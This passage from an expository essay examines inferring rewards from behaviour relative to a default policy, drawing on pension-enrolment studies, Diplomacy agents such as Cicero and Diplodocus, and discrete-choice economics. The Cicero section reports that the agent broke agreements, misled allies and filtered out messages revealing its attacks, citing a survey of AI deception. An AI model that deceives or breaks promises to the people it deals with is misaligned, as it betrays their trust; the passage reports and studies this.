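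Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that much of the effect fades. Data from over 100 US plans and a British panel showed the familiar large gains 12 months after enrolment, but only a modest increase in savings at 36 months. The observed inertia is consistent with a one-off cost of about $250 for changing one's arrangements, whereas earlier studies had estimated thousands of dollars. Choukhmane explains that employees who start without automatic enrolment can make up for low saving now by saving more later, so they lose less by putting off the decision than those studies assumed. The estimated strength of a habit therefore depends heavily on how much the analyst thinks people lose by keeping it.

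Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, as earlier research did, gives an average long-run increase in saving of 2.6% of income, but they estimate 0.6%. Part of the difference has little to do with habit, because employees change jobs, lose employer contributions they have not yet earned the right to keep, and withdraw 42% of their balances when they leave. But employees without automatic enrolment also raise their contributions faster than those with it, closing much of the gap in saving.

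Many employees refuse the automatic increases as well. At 21 firms, only 43% accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, and acceptance fell to 29% by the third. Acceptance was higher in data from the pension company Vanguard, at around 60%, but still well below the 85% in an influential earlier study.

These findings fit the habit view rather well, since people stay with the preset option when little depends on it and leave when more does. But the findings also limit how much behaviour the view can explain. The two groups of employees started from different default options and moved towards similar savings, which the difference in defaults cannot explain. The common level presumably reflects things that both groups share, including the wish for an income in old age. If an analyst pooled their records after three years and used the result as the default policy, subtracting it would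 remove that wish from the inferred rewards too, although many of the employees had overcome their inertia to act on it.

### From one person's default to a population's

None of the formal models above pools the behaviour of many people. Ortega and Braun assume a default, Jarrett and colleagues use a uniform one, and Lai and Gershman use each person's own average over many situations. A population-fitted default instead averages many people's behaviour in the same situation.

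Suppose that a woman has a neighbour in trouble on one evening in ten, and helps on 90% of those evenings. On other evenings there is nobody to help, so she helps on 9% of evenings overall. If that average is the default and λ = 1, the inferred reward for helping when the neighbour is in trouble is 4.5 points higher than for not helping. If the default is instead fitted to the population, and everybody else behaves as she does, the default for an evening when a neighbour is in trouble is also 90%. The inferred difference is then zero, because the value she shares with everybody else cancels out.

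A personal default also hides whatever a person values equally in every situation. In Lai and Gershman's shared-key condition, the simplest policy was to press the shared key every time, and this also earned the maximum reward. Anyone who did that would match her own average exactly, with a log-ratio of zero, so the comparison would not reveal that the key was rewarded at all, even though the reward is what made pressing it a habit. Similarly, if a woman tells the truth to everyone in every situation, her record contains no departures that could show how much she values honesty.

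A habit can therefore reflect what a person values. A routine saves effort, and it works well when it suits most of the situations a person meets. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) describes an experiment with a "safety action" that has a higher general value than the others. Somebody who ignores the situation altogether does best by choosing it every time, and the paper predicts that people will choose it more often as the time limit gets shorter. Economists who work on rational inattention, a theory with a nearly identical formula, interpret common choices in much the same way. Even in the pension data, keeping the preset option was not pure inertia. Madrian and Shea found signs that some employees took it as investment advice, and following such advice is a way of caring about one's savings.

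The evidence for habit shows that people would not choose uniformly at random if their rewards were removed, so h is not flat in the notation of the cancellation derivation. But a default fitted to the population contains h multiplied by the effect of the shared reward c, and nothing in these experiments suggests that c is flat too. Madrian and Shea could detect inertia because the company changed the default option, and Lai and Gershman could do so because they set the rewards themselves, but an analyst with only a pooled record has neither advantage.

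A defender of the population default could reply that people start from what others do. Children copy adults, and new employees copy their colleagues. If each person starts with the population's behaviour and then adjusts it to suit their own rewards, dividing by the population's behaviour looks legitimate for the same reason that dividing by the woman's own average was in the example with two keys.

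The reply works only if the analyst knows the behaviour that people copied, as it was before they adjusted it. The earlier population of concert-goers and museum-goers helps on 93.6% of evenings when choosing from a uniform default. If everyone then takes this pattern as their new default and chooses again, they help on 99.8% of evenings, and further rounds bring the figure closer to 100%. An analyst who divides the second round by the first recovers the reward for helping in full. An analyst who fits a default to current behaviour divides the second round by its own average, gets a ratio of one, and infers no reward for helping. As people keep copying and adjusting, their common behaviour owes more to the values they share, but the comparison reveals less of those values.

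Good predictions do not show whether the default is only habit, either. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, relies on a default that imitates human players to predict their moves. Such a default predicts a common move equally well whether the move comes from habit or from a shared wish to win.

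## The anchor policy in Cicero and other Diplomacy agents

In programs that play Diplomacy, the default policy is a model of how people play, which researchers on the game call the anchor policy. The reward is the game's score, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. These programs show what a designer gains by combining a human default with an explicit reward, and what happens to the aims that only the default contains when the reward gets more weight.

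### The game

Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins outright, but usually nobody does, and a common rule then divides the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If three players are left with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they get 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven shares add up to 100%, so the average is always 14.3%.

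On each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. Equal forces block each other, but a unit can add its strength to another player's unit, so most progress depends on allies. Promises are not binding. In a variant called no-press Diplomacy, the players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

The scoring rule counts only supply centres. A player gets nothing for keeping a promise or returning a favour unless it leads to more centres.

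### How piKL predicts moves

Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm for such games called piKL, which uses two neural networks. The first imitates human moves and serves as the anchor policy. The second, the value model, estimates each player's final score from the board position. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders for all of a player's units. There are too many actions to consider them all, so on each turn the program takes up to 30 likely ones for each player from the imitation network.

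To predict what everybody will do, piKL assumes that each player i chooses the policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, π₋ᵢ denotes the other six players' policies, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. This is the commuter's objective with τ in place of π₀. Unlike the commuter's choice, though, a Diplomacy player's best move depends on her neighbours' moves, and theirs depend on hers.

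The algorithm deals with this by repeating a calculation many times. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give it in its simplest form. In step t, piKL computes a new policy for each player,

π_new(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and Q(a) is the expected score of action a if the others follow the policies predicted so far. It then mixes the new policy into the prediction with a weight of 1/t:

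πₜ = (1 − 1/t) · πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · π_new.

In the tenth step, for example, the new policy makes up a tenth of the prediction. The predictions converge to an equilibrium in which no player could do better by changing policy, counting both the score and the penalty for leaving the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the KL divergence between a player's policy and the anchor is at most a constant divided by λ. They also prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, a small λ gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game without the penalty.

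### One λ for the program and several for everyone else

piKL uses a single λ, so it models all players as equally attached to the anchor. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces that single value with a probability distribution over several values and calls the result DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"). At each step the program draws a λ for each player. A higher λ represents a player who sticks more to the usual human moves and calculates less.

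Two no-press agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, use this algorithm and differ in the λ values used during training. After the first turn of a game, both agents predict moves with λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. But they choose their own moves with λ fixed at 0.0001, so their play depends almost entirely on the score.

The agents can do this because the games are anonymous. The other players do not know which player is the program, so they expect it to behave like anyone else, and they think it might retaliate if they attack it. The program benefits from this expectation even if it never retaliates. If the others could identify it, the program would have to assume in its predictions that they expect the λ it really uses.

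Cicero plays the full game, with negotiation. It predicts other players' moves using six λ values from 0.001 to 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and chooses its own with λ = 0.003. (It also adjusts the six values to how uncertain the position is, and multiplies all its λ values by ten on the first turn, so that it plays and expects a human variety of openings.)

An invented example shows how much the choice of λ matters. Suppose a neighbour has just helped a player, and people in the player's position return the help 80% of the time and attack the neighbour 20% of the time. The value model estimates that attacking would add 3 percentage points to the player's final score, whatever the others do.

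| λ | Where the programs use it | Chance of attacking for 3 points | Gain that makes both moves equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Cicero's predictions, highest value | 22% | 41.6 points |
| 0.1 | Diplodocus's predictions, highest value | 25% | 13.9 points |
| 0.03 | Cicero's training | 40% | 4.2 points |
| 0.003 | Cicero's own moves | over 99.9% | 0.4 points |
| 0.0001 | Diplodocus's own moves | almost 100% | 0.01 points |

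The last column shows the gain in score that would offset the human preference. It is λ times the logarithm of 4, because people prefer returning the help by 4 to 1. For its own move, Cicero takes the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ · log τ(a) rather than choosing at random from these probabilities, so it would attack for any gain above 0.4 points. For another player in the same position, Cicero's six values would on average give a 62% chance of an attack.

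### What the anchor adds

Jacob and colleagues measured how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 no-press games held out of the training data. They also had each version play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much as it did. With λ = 0.001, piKL beat the same kind of search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

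An anchor can improve the score even though it pulls the program away from the moves with the highest estimated score. Those estimates depend on what the other players will do, and the anchor improves the predictions of their moves. The advantage was smaller when Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players from a pool of eight different programs. In those games, piKL averaged 32.9%, a similar search without an anchor averaged 31.3%, and pure imitation averaged 7.9%.

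Programs that learn without human data do much worse at predicting people. DORA, an earlier agent, learned entirely by playing against copies of itself. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game its top choice matched human orders only 29.1% of the time. Bakhtin's teams explain in both papers that players can cooperate in many ways, and people use only a few of them. For example, a program that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

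Even a version of DORA that began with networks trained on human games moved away from human play during training. In a test population of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA itself and 28 to 29% for the two Diplodocus agents, whose anchor stayed fixed throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to the cooperative card game Hanabi. It uses a distribution over λ to represent people of different skill and a fixed anchor to prevent drift from human conventions.

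Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. All the players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid the participants by the hour to discourage collusion.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
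|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and include only players with at least five games. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

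Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One said that DORA didn't seem to "understand or account for vindictiveness". In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack. Another expert noticed that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. DORA had trained against opponents that play for the score, whereas people who have been attacked often want to get even.

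All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed a good deal about the details. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, while another rated it as very strong.

### Cicero and negotiation

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero on 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included conversations. Its anchor policy takes into account the players' messages to each other as well as the board. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own. When England gave a hostile reply, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and it attacked too.

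A policy based on imitation alone would be easy to fool. In another example, the imitation policy gave a 94% probability to England taking an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to take the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the policy now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as a sign of one. Cicero avoids this mistake because piKL also accounts for whether the move would be good for the player.

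Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. This put it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know that one player was a program, and nothing in their in-game messages suggested that they had noticed.

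Both the human data and the search for a high score contributed to this result. In simulated games, Cicero scored 32% against six agents that only imitated people, and an imitation agent scored 4.5% against six copies of Cicero. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced Cicero's value model with one trained only on human games, its score against the imitation agents fell to 25.8%.

Cicero plans its moves before it writes its messages. It chooses an action for itself and one for the other player, and a language model turns this plan into a message. For the other player, Cicero picks whichever action is best for Cicero among those the player is reasonably likely to take. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the resulting dialogue as "largely honest and helpful".

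Cicero's design limits this honesty. A message reflects the plan at the time of writing, but Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a sincere promise can lapse a minute later. The language model also sometimes writes messages that contradict the plan. In a test, a filter caught 65% of such messages. Another filter removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that reveals an attack to its victim.

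Researchers outside the project have been more critical. Peter Park and colleagues cite Cicero prominently in their survey of AI deception because it broke agreements and misled its allies. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed the human players through strategy, but its communication was limited, partly because it had difficulty deceiving and persuading people.

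Cicero also cooperated less than people did, by its developers' measure of coordinated support between players. Its orders in the league scored 2.6, compared with 3.5 for pairs of people. The orders it had planned before any conversation scored 2.1, so talking helped.

### What the anchor contains and what the score contains

Cicero is given its reward rather than inferring it, so the failure described earlier cannot occur inside it. It still has the same division between a default and a reward. The explicit objective contains only the score, while the anchor contains everything that shapes human play, including conventions about openings and alliances, the habit of returning favours, grudges, and any other aims that players share.

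People also play for the score, so the anchor contains that aim as well. None of the Diplomacy papers separates these parts, but the choice formula shows how they would combine. Suppose that people have a common habit h and a common aim c besides the score, such as punishing traitors, and that they choose with a regularisation strength λ_h. To keep the formula simple, suppose that they also estimate the score Q as the program does. The anchor is then

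τ(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(c(a)/λ_h) · exp(Q(a)/λ_h),

and putting it into piKL gives

π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(c(a)/λ_h) · exp(Q(a)/λ_h + Q(a)/λ).

The score now counts twice, once through the anchor and once through the explicit objective, which helps a program that is meant to play better than people. The common aim counts only once, through the anchor, so its weight does not change when a designer lowers λ. Suppose λ_h is 0.1 and people give equal weight to a point of score and a point of the common aim. With λ = 0.1, the program gives the score twice the weight of the common aim. With Cicero's λ of 0.003, it gives the score 34 times the weight, and with Diplodocus's 0.0001, about 1,000 times.

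When λ is low, the program still favors the action that people prefer if two actions have the same expected score. Bakhtin and colleagues intend this in Cicero, where the small λ makes the program choose the action that fits its conversations when several have similar values. But the program will choose an action that people prefer less if its expected score is slightly higher.

Grudges and favours still influence play to some extent at any λ, because they affect the score. If attacking a neighbour usually provokes revenge, the attacker ends up with fewer centres, and a value model trained on human-like play can learn this. The program may then avoid the attack because it would lower its expected score. DORA could not learn this from its training games, because no player in them behaved like an angry person.

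However, the value model can only learn about reactions to things in its input, which includes the board and recent orders but not the messages. It can therefore detect an attack on a recent ally but not a broken promise as such. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero relates dialogue only to the current turn's actions and does not model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A person who values keeping her word can do so without predicting the consequences of breaking it.

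The experts' comments on Diplodocus are only weak evidence of how this affects play. One expert thought that Diplodocus-Low reassessed its alliances every turn and so sometimes abandoned them before they brought any benefit, as one would expect of a player who cares only about the score. But Diplodocus-High chooses its moves with the same low λ, and another expert complained that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined.

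### Inferring players' rewards from the anchor

An analyst who did not know the rules of Diplomacy could try to infer each player's goals from their departures from the anchor policy. None of the Diplomacy papers does this, so the analysis that follows is hypothetical.

In the earlier example, people return a neighbour's help 80% of the time. For a player who does the same, loyalty and the wish to win both cancel out, as any shared value does, so the reward the analyst infers would leave out the purpose of the game as well as its conventions.

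A slightly less loyal player might return the help 60% of the time and attack 40%. With λ = 0.1, her inferred reward for attacking is the equivalent of 9.8 points of score higher than for helping. A program that used these inferred rewards with the same λ and a uniform default would attack 73% of the time, although she usually helps.

The analyst could instead take the score from the rule book and estimate only how strongly each player pursues it, by finding the λ that best fits her moves. This fails in a similar way. If a player behaves exactly like the anchor, the best fit is an infinite λ, and the analyst would wrongly infer that the score does not matter to her, when she pursues it about as much as others do. In Jacob and colleagues' test, adding the score with λ = 0.1 gave no clear improvement over the imitation policy in predicting human orders. The imitation policy had learned from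 people who were trying to win, so this result is not evidence that people hardly care about winning.

Errors in the anchor policy would also appear as rewards. After Russia's false thanks, the imitation policy predicted that England would move to Belgium. A player who saw through the message and moved to Norway would appear to strongly prefer Norway, when she had only avoided the network's mistake.

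The designers of Diplodocus and Cicero know the scoring rule and add the score themselves, so the wish to win is not lost. They add nothing for loyalty or revenge, and they could not work out from the rules how much to add. The wish to win would be lost most completely in Hanabi, where all the players share a single score.

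## The view that common behaviour reveals common value

If Diplomacy players return a neighbour's help four times as often as they attack, the simplest explanation is that they prefer to return it. Similarly, when most people choose an option, economists who study demand usually infer that people on average benefit from it, and use its popularity to estimate how much. On this view, a default policy fitted to a population is evidence of what its members value in common, and dividing by that policy when inferring rewards discards that evidence.

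### From market shares to average utility

Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, considered markets in which an economist can see how much of each product people buy but not who buys it. In the simplest version of the model, consumer i gets a utility (the economists' word for reward) of δⱼ + εᵢⱼ from product j. The first term, δⱼ, is the mean utility, which is the same for everybody. The second is a random personal component that averages out across consumers. Buying nothing is also an option, called the outside good, and its mean utility is zero. If everyone picks the option with the highest utility and the random components follow a particular bell-shaped curve (the extreme value distribution), the market share of product j is

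sⱼ = exp(δⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(δₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the products. The share of the outside good, s₀, has the same denominator with 1 on top. Dividing the two shares and taking logarithms gives the inversion, which the textbook chapter *Structural Econometrics and Demand Estimation* writes as

δⱼ = log sⱼ − log s₀.

If 20% of consumers buy a product and 10% buy nothing, the product's mean utility, δ, is log 2, or 0.69. This calculation uses the choice formula with λ = 1 and a uniform default, so anything that makes a product popular, including habit, raises δ.

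Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, extended the approach and applied it to almost every car model sold in the United States over twenty years. In the simple version, if a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same market share, a rise in the price of a BMW must lead equal numbers of extra buyers to choose each. To avoid this implausible result, Berry and his co-authors let people differ in how much they care about characteristics such as size. A buyer's utility is then the mean utility plus a personal deviation from it, much like the split between shared and individual reward. The economists keep both parts because they need both to predict demand.

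Once tastes differ in this way, the logarithm of a share no longer exactly equals the average utility. In the earlier example of helping, concerts and museums, people on average value helping at 4 and a museum visit at 0.5, a difference of 3.5, but the log-shares differ by 3.38. The half of the population that likes museums makes most of the visits, so museums are slightly more popular than the average taste would suggest. Berry and his co-authors therefore search numerically for the mean utilities that reproduce the observed shares.

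### Adding the default back

For an individual whose own choices are on record, the correction is simpler. Adding λ · log π₀(a) back to each of her inferred rewards leaves λ · log πᵢ(a), the same as with a uniform default. The concert-goer's figures, with λ = 1, are:

| | Help | Concert | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, population-fitted default | 0 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Logarithm of the default | −0.07 | −3.45 | −3.45 |
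| Sum | −0.07 | −3.07 | −4.07 |
| Sum, with the museum set to zero | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last row matches her true rewards. A program that starts from a uniform default and uses these rewards helps on 93.6% of evenings, as she does, and one that maximises them helps every evening instead of going to a concert. The correction also works for the woman who joined this population without caring about helping. Her inferred rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so she no longer appears to dislike helping.

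### Choosing where zero is

Behaviour does not reveal the constant in each situation, so setting the museum to zero in the last row was an assumption. Economists call such an assumption a normalisation. They usually pick an anchor action, whose reward the analyst claims to know. (This is unrelated to the anchor policy in Diplomacy.) In the market model, the anchor action is choosing the outside good. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero.

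Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards will be wrong and predictions for a changed environment may be too. Suppose a museum visit is worth 0 on dry evenings and 1 on wet ones, because it offers shelter. An analyst who sets its value to 0 on all evenings will underestimate the value of every activity by 1 on wet evenings.

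An anchor action also has to be common enough for the analyst to estimate its probability. Museum visits take up only about 3% of evenings, so a hundred evenings would contain about three of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a more general normalisation, in which the analyst fixes an average of the rewards in each situation:

Σₐ μ(a) · r(a) = g.

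Here μ is any policy the analyst chooses and g is the average reward under it. If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action is an anchor action. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each situation add up to zero. Rawat and Rust cite *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus, for the version in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation.

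The population's own policy is an obvious candidate for μ, because the analyst has already estimated it. But using it with g = 0 means assuming that people's usual behaviour gives them an average reward of zero. The concert-goer's true rewards of 4, 1 and 0 average 3.78 under the population's policy. The normalisation subtracts 3.78 from each, leaving 0.22, −2.78 and −3.78.

This normalisation does much less damage than dividing by the population's policy. It subtracts the same amount from every action in a situation, so helping is still worth 4 points more than the museum, but it loses the comparison between situations. Suppose a program can impose a curfew, under which people can only read or watch television at home, and both are worth 0 to everyone. By her true rewards, the concert-goer loses 3.79 for each evening under curfew. If the analyst has normalised the rewards for both kinds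 of evening, the program estimates the loss at 0.01, the amount by which her own choices suit her better than the population's would.

An analyst can avoid this by measuring g instead of assuming it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using a second dataset of outcomes for people who behaved in the usual way, such as patients under standard care. If a survey found that the concert-goer would average 3.78 under the population's policy, setting g to 3.78 would restore the rewards of 4, 1 and 0. In the paper's experiment with 20 actions, adding such outcome data recovered the rewards better than anchor-action methods that used behaviour alone.

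### Defaults that serve a purpose

A defender of the habit view could object that common behaviour starts from a default, however economists model it. Rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide what to find out before they choose, also includes a default, but derives it from the person's own interests.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider someone who does not know exactly what each action will bring. She has beliefs about the possible payoffs and can learn more before she acts, at a cost of λ per unit of information. One unit is a fixed reduction in her uncertainty, so the cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask. She may ask about anything she likes. If she learns in the best possible way, the probability that she takes action i when the true payoffs are v is

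Pᵢ(v) = P⁰ᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ).

This is the choice formula with P⁰ as the default. P⁰ᵢ is her own average probability of taking action i over all the payoffs she thinks possible, as in Lai and Gershman's theory of policy compression.

Her default is part of her best plan. Matějka and McKay prove that it is the set of probabilities that maximises the average, over the possible payoffs, of

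λ · log Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ).

This is the λ · log Z of the earlier sections, the most she can get after paying for information. At the maximum, every action that she ever takes satisfies the condition

average over v of [exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ)] = 1.

The expression in brackets is the factor by which the true payoffs multiply the action's default probability. If this factor averaged more than one for some action, she would gain by giving that action a higher default probability. An action that is worse than some other action whatever happens has a default probability of zero.

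A simplified version of Matějka and McKay's example shows how payoffs shape the default. A woman can take a train with a known payoff or a bus with an uncertain one. The bus is fast on half of all mornings, with a payoff of 1, and slow on the other half, with a payoff of 0. She can check the timetable or ask around, and λ is 0.5.

| Payoff of the train | Bus, on average (her default) | Bus, when fast | Bus, when slow |
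|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the train gets better, her default moves towards it. At 0.8 she always takes the train without checking on the bus, because checking is no longer worth the effort. She has this routine because the train is good, though an observer might call it mindless. If a whole town commutes by train for this reason, an analyst who subtracts the town's habit also removes evidence that the trains are good.

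The theory gives less support to adding the default back, though. When the train is worth 0.6, it is better than the bus by only 0.1 on average, but multiplying the logarithm of her default by λ gives a difference of 0.41. Her choices on a particular morning are also misleading unless the analyst compares them with her own average, as in the example with two keys. When the bus is fast, it is worth 0.4 more than the train, yet she takes it only half the time. The default contains information about value, but it reflects what she expected before she looked, and its logarithm does not measure how much she values an action.

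Choices alone may not show which account is right. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that rational inattention can produce the same choice probabilities as any model in a broad class where people know what they want and the randomness comes from unobserved tastes. The result holds for given prior beliefs and with a suitable measure of information costs. Rawat and Rust add that Matějka and McKay's theory covers a single decision. Over a series of decisions people also learn, so a model would have to track their changing beliefs.

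### Habit mistaken for value

Some habits serve no purpose, or no longer do. Suppose that the people in the helping example have the same rewards as before, but that without any reward they would spend 60% of their evenings helping, 20% at concerts and 20% in museums, perhaps because their parents took them along to help when they were children. The concert-goer now helps on 97.8% of evenings. Adding the default back gives her inferred rewards of 5.10 for helping, 1 for concerts and 0 for museums. The extra 1.10 for helping is the logarithm of 60/20, which reflects the habit rather than anything people value.

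The error exaggerates a real preference here, but it can also produce a false one. Suppose nobody in this population values helping. The concert-goer still helps on 45% of evenings, goes to a concert on 40% and visits a museum on 15%. The same calculation infers a reward of 1.10 for helping and 1 for concerts. A program that maximised these rewards would have her help every evening, for a true reward of 0, when a concert would have given her 1. In this case the subtraction would be better for her, because it ranks the concert first.

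| True habit | Shared reward for helping | Helping minus concert, true | Default subtracted | Default added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 3 | −0.38 | 3 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 4 | 3 | −0.38 | 4.10 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | −1 | −0.38 | 0.10 |

Subtracting the default policy removes both shared habits and shared rewards from the inference. Adding it back restores both but gives no way to tell them apart, so inertia in savings plans would also be counted as value.

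None of the normalisations removes the error, because each shifts all the rewards in a situation by the same amount, while habit affects some actions more than others. Berry and his co-authors mention habit only in passing. They list "past experience", along with style, prestige and reputation, among the influences on demand they cannot observe, all of which go into a car's mean utility.

Marketing researchers can account for habit better by following the same shoppers over time. Peter Guadagni and John Little's 1983 model of brand choice, which *Choice Modeling and Demand Estimation Seminar* credits with setting the pattern, includes a loyalty term based on past purchases, with more weight on recent ones. But a family may also buy the same coffee every week because it likes the coffee, so the loyalty term can include part of the value the family places on it.

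Matějka and McKay's formula suggests a cleaner way to measure the default. If two actions lead to the same result, and the person would know this if she looked, any difference in how often she takes them must come from the default. For example, if she gets the same mug from either of two buttons but presses the left one twice as often, her default favours the left button by two to one. An analyst rarely finds such a pair outside a laboratory. Helping a neighbour, for instance, has no equivalent that differs only in being less familiar.

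### Price, availability and force

The popularity of a product also depends on its price. *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand*, a set of lecture notes from Caltech, uses an example with three brands.

| Brand | Price | Share | Log-share compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | 25% | 0 |
| B | $2.00 | 30% | 0.18 |
| C | $2.50 | 45% | 0.59 |

The most expensive brand is the most popular. An analyst who compared utility with price in this table would conclude that people enjoy paying more. A likelier explanation is that C is better in some way that the table leaves out, and that its maker charges more because buyers know it. Berry and his co-authors split the mean utility accordingly:

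δⱼ = xⱼβ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ,

where xⱼβ is the contribution of the product's recorded characteristics, pⱼ its price, α the utility that a buyer gives up per dollar, and ξⱼ the quality that the economist cannot see. Since makers set prices with ξⱼ in mind, comparing products at different prices gives a biased estimate of α.

Economists solve this with an instrument, something that changes the price but is unrelated to the unseen quality. In an invented example, transport adds a dollar to the price of brand C in remote towns, where people have the same tastes as everyone else. If C's log-share relative to buying nothing is 0.5 lower in those towns, α is 0.5. C costs a dollar more than A, so setting price aside, people value it 0.59 + 0.5 = 1.09 more than A, almost twice the 0.59 inferred from the shares alone.

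For cars, Berry and his co-authors use production costs and the characteristics of competing models as instruments. A car with many close rivals tends to sell for little more than it costs to make, whatever its unseen quality. These instruments work only if unseen quality is unrelated to the recorded characteristics, which the economists themselves call a strong assumption. That assumption would fail if the makers of large cars tended to style them better.

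Helping a neighbour also takes time and effort. If people value the result at 6 and the effort at −2, the reward inferred from their behaviour is 4. A program that can help without tiring anyone should use the 6. Helping someone across town takes more effort than helping someone next door, so distance might serve as an instrument here, provided people did not choose their homes to be near the neighbours they care about.

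Availability also affects shares. If the museum opened only every other evening and the analyst did not know, its value estimated from log-shares would be about 0.7 further below that of helping, even though nobody had changed their mind about the museum. The car data similarly did not show who could use public transport or already had a used car, so Berry and his co-authors added an extra random term to the value of not buying.

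The level of mean utility depends on how many people could have bought something but did not. The economist Linqi Zhang points out that potential purchases are usually unobservable. Suppose the shares in the table describe 100 purchases. If 110 households were in the market, 10 bought nothing and C's mean utility is 1.50. If 200 were in the market, 100 bought nothing and C's mean utility is −0.80, which means people on average prefer buying nothing to buying C. The difference in mean utility between C and A is 0.59 in both cases. Similarly, an analyst who wanted to know how much people value helping would have to count the times they could have helped but did not.

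Behaviour can also be common because people have no real choice. In a town where nobody values helping, but anyone who spends an evening at a concert or a museum pays a fine that hurts as much as losing 4 points of reward, residents would help on 93.6% of evenings. Their records would look exactly like those of the people who value helping at 4. An analyst who knew about the fine could treat it as a price, but couldn't estimate its effect from the town's records if every resident had always faced the same fine. If the town abolished the fine, its residents would help on 21% of evenings, while a program that had learned a reward of 4 for helping would continue to help on 93.6%.

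## The view that the default and the reward should stay together

Subtracting the population's default loses the value people place on helping, and adding it back treats the effects of habits and fines as values. A program can avoid both errors by leaving the inferred reward unchanged and always using it with the default. The reward and the default together reproduce a person's behaviour exactly, as they did for the concert-goer.

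On this view, why people help doesn't matter. The program correctly predicts how often they help whether they care about their neighbours, grew up helping, or would be fined for not helping, so nobody has to work out how much of the default comes from habit and how much from values.

### Prior and evidence in language models

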